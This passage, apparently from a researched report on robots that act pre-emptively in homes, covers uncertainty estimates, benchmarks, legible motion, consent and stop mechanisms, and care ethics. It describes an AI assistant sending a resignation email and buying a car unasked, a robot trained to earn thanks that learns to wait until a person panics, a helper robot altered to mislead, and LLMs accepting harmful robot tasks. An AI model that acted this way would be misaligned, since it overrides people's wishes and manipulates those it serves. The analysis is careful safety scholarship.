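With 99 examples and ε = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th score. Suppose that score is 0.75, so the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25. Tonight the model gives 0.60 to telling the woman where her stick is, 0.30 to bringing it, 0.07 to doing nothing and 0.03 to waking the visitor. The first two actions qualify, so the robot asks. If the model had given 0.85 to telling her, only that action would qualify and the robot would speak.

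The remaining actions will then include the right one at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. An overconfident model gets high error scores on the examples, so the robot keeps more actions and asks more often.

But the guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the examples. If developers collected theirs in kitchens during the day, it doesn't apply to a bedroom at three in the morning. The guarantee is also an average, so the robot could be right nearly every time about cups and wrong much more often about falls. A stricter guarantee also needs more data. Developers need at least 999 examples to guarantee that the robot leaves out the right action at most once in 1,000 times without keeping every option.

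Conformal prediction also treats all mistakes alike, so confusing two mugs counts as much as leaving someone to fall. The robot therefore still needs the decision rule's estimates of how bad each outcome would be, both to decide whether a question is worth the delay and to choose an action if nobody answers.

### Refusing, judging feasibility and asking for help

Google DeepMind tests some of these decisions in ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark it introduced on 30 July 2026 with the planning model Gemini Robotics ER 2. The planner is a vision-language model (VLM) that can call other software as tools, including the vision-language-action model (VLA). According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

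It is useful to test these together, because a useless model could get a perfect score on any one of them. For example, it could avoid carrying out unsafe commands by refusing every command, or catch every case where it should ask by always asking.

Google's launch posts give no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic and refer readers to a separate safety technical report. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, does reproduce the company's results on two related tests, one of following safety instructions and the other of recognising when people are within a metre:

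| Model | Safety instructions | Human proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planner halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. In two tests run by its developer, the model did far better than ER 1.6, which Google released only months earlier. These results need independent confirmation, and neither test measures whether the model asks when it should.

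In the bedroom example, the robot's judgement of whether it can bring the stick may matter most. According to Google's own figures, as reported by Utomo, the Gemini Robotics 2 VLA succeeded 74.2% of the time at general picking and placing on a two-armed robot with grippers. If the woman's robot did as well, and a failed attempt helped nobody, bringing the stick would avert about 45% of the harm instead of 60%. The fall risk would then have to exceed 55%, rather than 12.5%, for bringing the stick to be better than speaking. A humanoid picking things up from the floor succeeded 45.7% of the time. At that rate, bringing the stick would avert less harm than speaking, so the robot should never choose it.

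These rates may already have improved, since *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer VLA in November. The planner would still need the success rate for this object in this place. ER 2 is better than its rivals at judging how far a task has progressed, but it assigns a video frame to the correct one of five stages only 57.4% of the time. A robot that can't tell whether it is holding the stick will also have trouble judging when to give up and call for help.

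Utomo reports that the live-video version of ER 2 accepts one frame a second, which also limits the robot's timing. The robot would get about eight frames between the woman sitting up and reaching the door.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), advises against relying on the model for safety-critical applications, including healthcare and any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. That would seem to rule out using it to prevent an 80-year-old's fall, though developers could still use it to decide whether a robot should offer someone a cup of tea.

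## Carrying out the action so that people can understand, refuse and stop it

When the robot comes through her bedroom door with the stick, the woman has to guess what it will do next. She can object in time only if she can tell where it is going, and the robot must stop when she objects.

### Paths that reveal the goal

Robots usually take the most efficient path, which is often the shortest. The shortest paths to two neighbouring places are almost the same at the start, when an onlooker most needs to tell them apart. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets someone who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014)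 compares this to handwriting. People expect a diary to be in its owner's everyday scrawl, which is predictable but hard to read.

Their model assumes that the onlooker does inverse planning on the robot. In simplified form, she gives each possible goal G this probability:

Pr(G | path so far) ∝ Pr(G) × exp(−detour)

detour = cost of the path so far + lowest cost from here to G − lowest cost from the start to G

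If the robot has gone out of its way for someone heading to G, then G is probably not its goal. The legibility of a whole path is the average probability that the onlooker gives to the real goal, G*, with early moments counting more:

legibility = ∫ Pr(G* | path up to t) × (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

where T is how long the movement takes.

Suppose the woman is still sitting on the bed with the light on, and the robot wants to lean the stick against a chair. The chair and the woman are both four metres into the room, the chair one metre to the left of the doorway and the woman one metre to the right. Each metre of travel carries a penalty of 5 (another invented number), and she initially thinks the robot is equally likely to be heading for the chair or for her. If it drives straight from the doorway to the chair, she is only 68% sure after the first metre that it isn't coming to her. If it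 drives the first metre at 45 degrees to the left and then turns towards the chair, she is 88% sure by the turn, and the trip is only 18 centimetres longer.

How sure she is of the robot's goal also depends on what she expected beforehand. If she thinks a robot entering her room at night is three times as likely to be coming for her as going to the chair, she will be 42% sure it is going to the chair if it takes the straight path, and 71% sure if it takes the bent one. So the robot needs an estimate of her beliefs to choose a path she will understand.

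The formula can favour absurdly exaggerated paths because its imaginary onlooker can only choose among the listed goals and never concludes that the robot is broken. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far the robot could depart from the expected path. In their studies with novices, legible planning made the robot's goal significantly clearer within that limit, but motion beyond it confused people and made them significantly less confident that they knew the goal. Tests in the 2014 paper with a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a human also showed that legibility and predictability conflict in practice.

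People can't see a bent path in the dark, so the robot should turn on a light first. It can also look at the chair before moving, which would show the woman where it is going sooner than any path could. Liu and colleagues argue that a humanoid's posture, gaze and approach must be legible, but that it doesn't need a realistic face. They recommend a neck that can turn and tilt separately from the body, so that the robot can glance at something without turning its whole torso.

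### A sequence for help that nobody requested

Legible motion shows where the robot is going but not why, and it doesn't give the woman a say. A robot that helps unasked can go through five steps:

1. **Signal.** Make its presence known from a distance, with a light or a quiet sound.
2. **Say what it intends.** Name the object and the action in one short sentence.
3. **Leave time to refuse.** Wait, or do only things that don't yet affect the person.
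4. **Begin with a reversible step.** Do the part that is easiest to undo first.
5. **Stop at any sign of refusal.** This includes a raised palm, a step back or a push against the robot, as well as the word "no".

The steps can overlap, which matters when the woman will reach the door in eight seconds and fetching the stick takes six. If the robot is in the hall and can switch on her lamp remotely, the sequence might look like this:

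| Time | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0–1 s | Switches on the lamp and stays where it is |
| 1–3 s | Says "It's the robot. Your stick is in the hall, I'm getting it" and moves towards the stick |
| 3–5 s | Picks up the stick without entering the bedroom |
| 5–7 s | Brings it slowly to one side of the doorway and holds out the handle |

She has about four seconds to refuse after the robot finishes speaking, and the robot never blocks her way. If she says nothing, she may have agreed or may not have heard, so the robot can hold out a stick, which she can ignore, but it shouldn't take her arm.

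Some steps are less reversible than they look. The robot has just told her that the stick is in the hall. If she refuses while it is carrying the stick, and it leaves the stick in the doorway, it has given her a new false belief about where the stick is. It should put the stick back or tell her where it is now. The robot also can't take back what it says, so its first sentence should contain only what she needs to know, which at three in the morning doesn't include the fact that her guest moved the stick.

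The robot also has to recognise a refusal quickly. A VLM is too slow for this, as it is for avoiding collisions, so a simple program should listen for a few words such as "no". It will sometimes stop the robot by mistake, for example when a person is talking to herself. The delay is usually a few seconds, whereas ignoring a real refusal could teach her that refusing is pointless.

If she loses her balance, the robot has no time to say a two-second sentence before it acts. It has to act immediately, with as little force as will help, and speak as it does so. Once she is steady, it should let go and explain what it did and why. As with the stick, the robot should ask her during the day whether she would want this and where it may take hold of her. It should not take any emergency action she rules out.

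### When people welcome unrequested help

People seem to like unrequested help most when it is clearly useful and easy to anticipate. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built seven-layer towers of toy bricks from memory, with one brick in each layer out of reach. Each person built one tower alone, one with a small wheeled robot that helped only when asked, and one with the robot fetching the distant bricks and pointing out mistakes unasked.

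Although people were fastest on their own, 67% preferred the robot that helped unasked and 78% considered it the most useful. The robot that waited for requests was preferred by 28%, because they wanted more control. Only one person preferred to work alone. In an earlier experiment by Baraglia and colleagues (2017), which Arreghini and colleagues built on, people collaborated best with a robot that helped whenever it could, but most wanted to decide when it should start.

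A hidden operator controlled the robot in the tower experiment, so it understood the task about as well as a person would. The robot also did the same thing at the same point in every layer of the tower. The study is good evidence that people like well-timed help, but it doesn't show that a robot can time its help that well by itself.

*When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared two robots that both took some initiative. In a simulated hospital, 32 people who weren't hospital workers prepared a tray of food, drinks and pills for a patient. One robot followed them around, offered help whenever they moved or turned, and asked them to look at it while talking. The other kept its distance and offered help only at certain moments, such as when someone turned to face it or reached a difficult part of the task.

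People rated the insistent robot as significantly more intrusive than the selective one (2.88 out of 5, compared with 1.91). But 14 people preferred the insistent robot, 15 preferred the selective one, and three had no preference. Some who chose the selective robot said the other robot's frequent interventions were overbearing and made them feel less competent. Those who chose the insistent robot agreed that it intruded more but liked the company in an unfamiliar place. People also reported feeling less supported and more isolated with the selective robot.

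The insistent robot spoke 28 times per session and the selective one 26, so the difference in intrusiveness probably came less from the amount of talking than from people being followed and told to pay attention. A household robot could speak up when it has something useful to report, as long as it doesn't follow people from room to room.

More initiative can also get in the way of the task. Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026), in *When May I Help You?*, put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with a child-sized humanoid robot. For half the pairs, the robot answered only when someone used its name. For the other half, it responded to everything anyone said and offered help after 90 seconds of silence. The robot averaged 98 exchanges per session when it took the initiative and 29 when it waited to be addressed. Ten of the 14 pairs escaped when it took the initiative, compared with 13 of 14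 when it waited.

Vitry and colleagues describe this as a non-significant trend, with a p-value of 0.077. That value matches a calculation that counts the two members of a pair as separate results, though they succeed or fail together. Counting each pair once gives about 0.33, so a difference this large could easily be chance. A clearer finding is that people who had used language models before solved the early puzzles faster with the quiet robot. The talkative robot could not judge whether a remark was meant for it, so the experiment shows the effect of taking initiative indiscriminately more than of taking initiative in general.

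### Feeling incompetent, watched or rushed

Even useful help can threaten people's sense of being competent and independent. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments, with 761 and 571 people, about imagined situations at work. In the first, people imagined preparing a client presentation when ChatGPT or a colleague offered help, either unasked or in response to a request. Unrequested help felt more threatening than requested help, which in turn made people less willing to accept the help or use the AI again.

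In the second experiment, it made no significant difference whether the AI offered help and waited or went ahead without asking. This suggests that asking politely doesn't remove the insult, which is a problem for the sequence above. Asking still lets people say no, which is reason enough to do it. It may also help to say "Your stick is in the hall", which is about something that somebody else moved, rather than "Do you need help walking?", which is about her. However, Harari and Amir studied office work on a screen, and someone who needs a stick to cross the room may feel differently about being offered one.

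A robot that helps unasked also has to pay attention all the time. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) cites a study in which smart speakers that spoke up unprompted made people more worried about privacy, because they realised that the speakers might always be listening. The robot in the hall knows about the stick only because it watched the visitor, so a helpful remark about the stick reminds the household how much the robot records.

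Timing affects whether people can understand, refuse and stop an action. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 16 people used SpotMe, an assistant that is not a robot, and 13 gave its timing one of the top three ratings on a seven-point scale. But one person felt "pressure" and "self-consciousness" when it responded while they were still forming a thought, and another wanted it to think further ahead. The same delay can therefore be too short for one person and too long for another. A robot could start with a cautious delay and adjust it for each person, as long as it doesn't experiment with delays when someone might fall.

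The evidence about explanations is weaker. The selective robot in the hospital study sometimes gave a reason for its offer, for example that the person seemed to have reached a form with unknown answers. But it also kept its distance and spoke at different moments, so nobody can tell how much the reasons contributed. To find out, researchers would have to keep the robot's movements and timing the same and vary only whether it gives a reason.

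People may also need less unrequested help from robots than from each other. Some participants in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) thought they would ask for help sooner and more often if the helper were a robot. Their comments included fears of bothering someone or being judged. This favours waiting for a request when the person knows there is a problem, but the woman can't ask because she doesn't know there is one.

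None of these studies closely resembles her situation. The average ages in the three robot studies were between 28 and 33, and the participants were awake, expecting a robot and in no danger. The studies also tested individuals or pairs with a shared task, while the woman has a sleeping guest. *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (Tanjim, Mayen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on robots that act unasked among groups and questions whether designers take enough account of how the people in a group are related.

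### People who follow a robot that has already made a mistake

The sequence relies on people refusing when the robot is wrong, but in a well-known experiment they followed it anyway. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot guide people to a room, guiding half of them badly. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in, including those who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't go back to the door they had used.

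The participants may have suspected that the fire wasn't real, or assumed that a university's emergency robot knew about an exit they didn't. A real fire might make them more careful, or it might make them even more dependent on guidance. But a later paper, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024), also reports that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't. According to *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020), research is mixed on whether a robot's performance changes this reliance, but politeness, speech and a human-like face tend to increase trust. So the features that make a robot pleasant to live with can also make people less likely to question it.

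This weakens refusal as a safeguard. If the woman objects to only one in five of the robot's mistaken suggestions, the robot will act on the rest, probably including its mistake about the umbrella.

A robot can make it easier for people to disagree by saying what it saw and how sure it is. If it says "I think your stick is in the hall, but check by the door", the person knows what to check, and saying this takes hardly any longer than stating a wrong location confidently. Developers should also not treat a person's agreement as evidence that the robot was right, because training on those responses would then reward the robot for sounding convincing.

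### Stopping a robot that has to balance

When words and gestures fail, somebody has to be able to stop the robot physically. Machines can stop in three ways: by cutting power to the motors immediately, by braking under control and then cutting power, or by braking under control and keeping the power on to hold still. For a robot arm bolted to a table, cutting power immediately is usually safest.

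A standing humanoid, however, needs its motors to stay upright. They correct its balance many times a second, and without them its knees and hips fold. If nothing slowed the fall, hips that start 90 centimetres up would hit the floor in about 0.43 seconds, too soon for an unsteady person to get out of the way. Locking the joints doesn't fully solve the problem, because a robot that freezes in mid-step can topple. This is why Agility's Digit makes a controlled stop before it loses power.

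In August 2026, a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell onto its back during a demonstration and thrashed its arms and legs. Its remote-control connection had reportedly failed, and engineers struggled to restrain it and power it down, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026). Báo Lâm Đồng's *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục* (2026) reports that the lost signal disabled the robot's balance and that staff had to hold it down by force.

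The footage is better evidence than the explanation for the robot's behaviour, because none of these reports cites a technical investigation. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) traces the footage to a video report by the Chinese portal Cnwest. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the behaviour to a malfunction, not to the robot acting independently. The software may have kept trying to balance the robot when it was already lying down, but nobody has confirmed this.

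Even without a confirmed cause, the incident shows that the right way to stop a humanoid depends on its posture. Once the robot was on its back, it could no longer fall, so cutting the power would have been safe. A humanoid needs a safety controller that detects whether it is standing, crouching or lying down. The controller must also work without the remote link, since losing that link may be the reason to stop. People need to be able to trigger it without reaching between moving limbs.

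After the incident, a column in Mint (2026) called for household robots to have a hardware switch that cuts power to movement without needing Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's cooperation. The switch should be independent in this way, but cutting power instantly to a standing humanoid could bring it down on whoever pressed the switch. A better switch would start a controlled crouch and a separate timer, which would cut the power after a few seconds even if the crouch failed. This wouldn't prevent every fall, because humanoids can also lose their balance when nobody has pressed a switch. In October 2026, Unitree's new H2-X humanoid stumbled after a failed side flip and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

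The woman's robot has wheels, so it can stop driving without falling over. Stopping its hands safely is harder. If it is gripping her elbow when someone presses the stop switch, opening the hand takes away her support and locking it traps her. A sturdy handle on the robot's body would avoid this problem, because she would hold the robot instead and could let go whenever she liked.

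## How pre-emptive behaviour can harm people even when it is meant to help

A robot can harm the person it is trying to help even if it announces what it is doing, waits for objections and stops on command. Researchers know more about how a humanoid might hit someone than about how it might gradually reduce that person's independence. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which concentrated on physical safety, while fewer dealt with ethics and society.

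### Acting on a misread wish

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) uses hypothetical cases to show what can happen when a language model infers people's intentions and can also act on them. In one, an office worker complains to an AI assistant about his boss. The assistant takes this as a wish to resign and sends a resignation email, when he only wanted someone to clarify his new project. In another, someone says how much he wants an expensive car, and the assistant buys it instead of opening a savings account.

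The worker can at least tell his boss that the email was a mistake. Many physical actions can't be taken back at all. Suppose that the woman with the walking stick puts down the phone and says she never wants to hear from her son again. The next morning a letter from him arrives, and the robot is 95% sure that she would want it gone. If shredding the letter is worth 1 point when the robot is right and −50 when it is wrong, the expected value is:

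0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55

If the robot puts the letter in a drawer and tells her where it is, that might be worth 0.8 when she wants it gone and −1 when she doesn't, for an expected value of 0.71. So the same inference justifies putting the letter away but not shredding it. With these numbers, shredding is better only if the robot is more than about 99.6% sure she wants it gone.

A correct inference may not stay correct. Street points out that mental and emotional states are temporary, so a system that aligns itself with them can quickly become misaligned again. The woman may have meant what she said on the phone and regretted it by the next morning. A robot that acts on inferred wishes should therefore check how old the inference is, especially before it does something permanent.

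The best argument for acting before being asked is that doing nothing can also cause permanent harm. If a robot holds back because it isn't sure what a woman wants, she may fall and break her hip. This argument supports switching on a lamp, which she can switch off again, much more strongly than it supports gripping her arm, which could itself cause the fall.

### Wishes that a robot should not help with

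A robot can also do harm by correctly inferring what a person wants and helping them do it. Street notes that people can have inappropriate, uninformed or pathological desires, such as a desire to hurt somebody, and that an AI system may sometimes have to thwart a goal it has inferred accurately.

When a wish is based on a mistake, like the woman's wish to walk to the door, the robot can correct the mistake and see whether the wish changes. When someone wants to hurt another person, the robot should refuse to help, and if an attack is about to happen, there is a case for getting in the way.

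A robot needs less certainty to refuse a request than to obstruct someone. If a man who has been drinking asks for his car keys, a robot that declines to fetch them leaves him no worse off than if he had no robot. A robot that hides the keys or blocks the front door restricts what he can do, and if he only wanted to get his coat out of the car, it has done so without preventing any harm.

The hardest wishes to deal with are those that endanger only the person who has them.

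### Preventing every risk

*The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) uses the example of an elderly person opening a drawer of sharp kitchen knives to show how much the right response depends on who the person is. Springing on her to restrain her would normally be inappropriate, but it might be obligatory if she had severe suicidal tendencies. If she has mild dementia and lives at home, even a warning could be inappropriate and irritating. A carer should put the knives out of a young child's reach.

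They accept that it would be hard to object to a robot stopping someone who was about to walk into heavy traffic, but they worry about who decides what counts as dangerous. A robot might take away a child's doughnuts to prevent obesity, or a bottle of alcohol from an older woman in case she got drunk and fell. They also argue that a robot that keeps an old person out of certain places could amount to "imprisonment in the home without trial". Carers can already restrict people's liberty in some circumstances, but legal procedures determine when. A robot could impose the same restriction without anyone having made a decision about that person.

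Sharkey and Sharkey also thought that robots were bad at working out people's intentions, such as when a child piles up blocks to reach a window handle. This criticism is now partly out of date. The leading models in ASIMOV-2.0's tests recognised most dangers in written scenarios, but they were less reliable at judging how an action would change the risk, and a robot that restrains people relies on that judgement.

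Pre-emptive help also takes away people's practice at doing things themselves. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, warn that nursing home residents who rely on a robot for simple tasks, such as turning on the light, could lose mental stimulation and gradually some of their autonomy. They present this as a plausible risk and did not measure it.

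Even a very small loss of practice can change what the robot should do. Earlier, bringing the stick carried a penalty of 3 points, telling the woman where it was carried a penalty of 0.5, and a fall counted as 100. Suppose that each time the robot brings the stick, she loses a little strength or confidence, and her chance of falling on every later walk rises by 0.01 percentage points. Over the next 365 walks, that adds:

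365 × 0.0001 × 100 = 3.65 points

The penalty for bringing the stick then rises from 3 to 6.65, and the robot should bring it only when the risk of a fall is above about 31%, not 12.5%. A developer could easily miss this, because a week-long trial would record the falls the robot prevented but not the strength she lost over a year.

Writers on care ethics disagree about how to rank values such as autonomy and safety. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a framework by Sorell and Draper for robots that live with older people. It covers autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness, and puts autonomy above the rest. In an international study, focus groups of older people and carers agreed with this ranking, except when safety was at risk. A robot that acts to prevent harm will usually be acting when safety is at risk, so if any risk is enough to override autonomy, the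 exception will apply to most of the robot's preventive actions.

In van Wynsberghe's framework, which Zhong and Schmiedel also describe, carers need attentiveness, responsibility and competence, and the person receiving care plays an active part through reciprocity. A robot that notices a need and meets it skilfully can be attentive and competent but leave the person with nothing to contribute. If it instead asks, "Your stick is in the hall, shall I bring it?", the person has a part to play.

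### The reply from people who want the help

Many people who need help already have to fit their days around other people's schedules. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, most participants (seven) believed a robot could increase their sense of freedom, because they could do what they wanted without waiting for an assistant, a nurse or a relative. One said that having people in the house all the time felt like being at "work" because of the pressure to be pleasant, and thought it would be easier to relax with a robot.

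This is a strong reason to doubt that human care always leaves people freer. But these participants valued being able to do things when they chose, which supports using a robot that responds to requests. It supports using a robot that acts unasked only if the robot predicts their choices well. If it often guesses wrong, they have to do the work of supervising it.

Evidence also suggests that people want some kinds of unrequested help much less than other kinds. *Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems* reports that older people were less willing than younger ones to accept a robot's reminders about meals and drinks. The paper suggests that a reminder can sound like an order and that an offer of help can threaten someone's self-image.

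People may also have less choice about the robot than it appears. *Robots in aged care* accepts that there is a case for robots when the people receiving care have chosen them, but warns that emphasising this case too much could make it a self-fulfilling prophecy, with designers deciding which options older people have. If a town replaces its evening carers with robots, a man may choose a robot because his only alternative is going to bed at five.

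Relatives can put pressure on people too. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) quotes concerns about families who force a robot on somebody who is capable of deciding for herself. It also quotes a finding that older people with dementia did not know how to turn on or off PARO, a robot seal whose power switch is hidden between its tail fins. Even someone who freely consented to the robot can't withdraw that consent if she can't find the switch.

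A reasonable compromise is to make the robot's preventive actions easy to override. For example, the robot could turn off a cooker that someone had forgotten and let them turn it back on. It would use force only against an immediate and severe danger, and any lasting restriction would go through the same procedures that apply to human carers.

### How one changed line turned a helper into an opponent

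To help someone, a robot has to predict how she will react to what it does, and it can use the same prediction to steer her behaviour. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed that a robot designed to help people needs only small changes to steer them instead.

They had two NAO robots play a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot stood in for a person who didn't know which was which. The other robot, the assistant, knew the answer. About once a second, the assistant did the following:

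1. It worked out which button the "person" was heading for from the direction of movement.
2. It considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button.
3. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, assuming that the person would go wherever it pointed.
4. It scored how good each outcome was for the person and for itself.
5. It combined the two scores into one value and chose the action with the highest, provided that the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2.

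The score in step 4 depends on d, the final distance in metres from the wrong button:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Someone who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away from it scores almost 1. The researchers then changed only the line of code for step 5:

| Version | Value of an action | If the person heads for the right button | If the person heads for the wrong button |
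|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Person's score | Doesn't interfere | Waves its arms towards the right one |
| Competitive | Robot's own score | Takes the right button itself | Takes the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the person's score | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

The change was so small because the software keeps prediction separate from evaluation. The prediction "If I point left, she will go left" is true whether the robot is designed to help her win or make her lose. The aggressive robot needs this prediction as much as the ethical one does, because it can't mislead her without predicting her response. The three versions also correspond to weights in Alamdari and colleagues' formula. The ethical robot gives its own reward a weight of 0 and the person's a weight of 1, the competitive robot does the reverse, and the aggressive robot gives the person's welfare a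 weight of −1.

The experiment shows that the code is easy to change. It doesn't show whether people are easy to mislead, because the "person" was a robot programmed to follow any pointing. The researchers also repeated each condition only three times. A person might stop trusting the assistant after losing once or twice, though the behaviour of the participants who followed a faulty robot during a fire alarm suggests that they might not.

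Street cites psychological studies of children in which ringleader bullies had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. So there is no reason to expect a robot to become kinder as it gets better at reading people.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered having the robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation. The risk of misuse alone isn't a reason to give up robots, since almost any useful tool, including a kitchen knife, can be misused. But tampering is harder to notice in a robot than in a knife, because the owner can't tell by looking at the robot that a software update has changed one line of code.

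### Steering people without meaning to

A robot can steer people even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose a manufacturer trains its robots to earn thanks. If the robot tells the woman straight away that her stick is in the hall, there is a 20% chance that she thanks it. If it waits until she has reached for the stick and found nothing, she is frightened and the chance rises to 80%. A robot that maximises thanks will learn to wait, even though nobody has programmed it to frighten her. To her, it seems to help whenever she needs it.

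The robot has other ways to influence her. It could park in front of the stairs to keep her on the ground floor, or bring up a paid service when she is tired. Street warns that people may find it hard to notice, and therefore to challenge, what an AI system leaves out. For example, the woman can object to something the robot says, but she may not notice that it didn't give her a reminder.

Some influence is unavoidable, and much of it is good. Zapata and colleagues' robot drove up to a backpack so that people would walk round it. One way to tell good influence from harmful influence is to ask whether it would still work, and whether the person would still accept it, if she knew exactly what the robot was doing. People who learned why the robot was standing by the backpack would still walk round it, and would probably be grateful. The woman would want a different robot if she learned that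 this one had waited for her to panic.

Developers can test for this by giving the robot pairs of situations that differ only in what the manufacturer stands to gain. If the robot's timing or choice of words changes, it is serving the manufacturer.

### Unequal treatment

A robot's predictions about a person can depend on how its software categorizes that person. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) put descriptions of people into prompts for robots and measured the probability that a language model gave to each possible answer. They tested GPT-3.5, a cloud model, and Mistral 7B, which can run locally.

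One of the prompts about people's preferences asked whether a person would want the robot to stand close, at a moderate distance or far away. GPT-3.5 chose "far" for only one description, an autistic person. The prompt gave no other information about that person, so the word "autistic" alone determined what the robot would assume.

Other results were worse:

- **Work.** When choosing someone to carry a heavy box, GPT-3.5 gave nondisabled people a probability 98 points higher on average than disabled people. For cooking dinner the gap was 67 points, whatever the disability.
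- **Facial expressions.** GPT-3.5 had the robot show sadness to blind, paralysed and Palestinian people, among others, and happiness or surprise to most people. Mistral chose disgust for Jewish, Muslim, Christian and Iraqi people.
- **Trust.** GPT-3.5 was more than 70% sure that a robot should place low trust in people described as "mute" or "gypsy".

Some of the bias was against advantaged groups, as both models tended to give a low rescue priority to groups such as white and able-bodied people. The bias also depended on the word used for a group. Mistral associated "gypsy" with a dirty room much more strongly than "Romani", though in English the two words refer to the same people.

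In a separate test, the researchers asked four chatbots from December 2023 to rate 31 harmful tasks for a robot. HuggingChat accepted ten, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. The only task all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids without permission. The prompt described this as moving the aids into a corner, which sounds like tidying up. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. So a check for harmful words could allow a robot to tidy away the woman's stick and leave her unable to cross the room.

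These models are old, and newer ones may do much better. The researchers ran the test of harmful tasks only once under each condition, and the prompts on discrimination forced the models to answer questions that a sensible person would refuse. Leaving words such as "autistic" out of the prompt may not be enough to prevent harm, because a robot with a camera can pick up many of the same characteristics. A robot also needs some of this information to help people, such as whether a man uses a wheelchair. However, Azeem and colleagues found that more specific descriptions, such as "trans man", could trigger harmful associations that "man" did not.

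### Reading people who don't behave as the model expects

These tests used labels, whereas a household robot mostly infers what people want from how they behave. Those inferences can be wrong for disabled people even without any prejudice in the training data. Suppose a man in a wheelchair goes to the bathroom by a route that passes the kitchen and is six metres longer than the shortest one, which has a step. If the robot's inverse planner assumes he can manage the step and applies a penalty of 0.5 per metre, the longer route has a relative likelihood of exp(−3), or about 0.05, if he only wants the bathroom, and 1 if he also wants something from the kitchen. Starting from even odds, the robot would assign a 95% probability to his wanting something from the kitchen. If the planner accounted for his being unable to use the step, the route would be equally likely either way and the probability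 would stay at 50%.

A robot that tracks people's beliefs through their line of sight will make a similar mistake with a blind woman who heard the visitor pick up the stick, concluding that she doesn't know. It may also misread someone whose face doesn't show pain in the usual way. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports that people described bots' lack of warmth as "robotic", a word that others often apply to autistic people. It warns that making bots more expressive in response may reinforce the idea that atypical expression is less human.

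A robot can also infer correctly what someone needs and still be wrong about who should provide it. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, the participants unanimously opposed using robots to care for their older relatives, and most saw it as a violation of family values. A robot that correctly infers that a grandfather is hungry and brings him dinner may still offend his family. The study shows that people want different things from care, but it does not show whether robots infer needs less accurately in some cultures. To find that out, testers would have to compare what a robot inferred with what people from each group said they had wanted, and report false alarms and missed needs separately.

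### Watching the house all day

To notice false beliefs like the woman's, the robot has to record where people were, what they saw and what they missed, which is much more intimate than a list of commands.

Sharkey and Sharkey point out that someone with Alzheimer's disease may forget that a robot is there and speak as if in private. They suggest that the robot do something like knock before it enters, and show a large flashing light when it records. If the person did not consent while still able to, they suggest destroying all recordings after any immediate medical use.

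People disagree about how much monitoring is needed to keep someone safe. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues about a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff worried about dignity and wanted the filming to stop as soon as the person asked. Caregivers saw the filming as necessary for their work, even if it infringed the person's dignity. The researchers then designed software that works out the positions of the person's joints from camera images instead of storing the footage.

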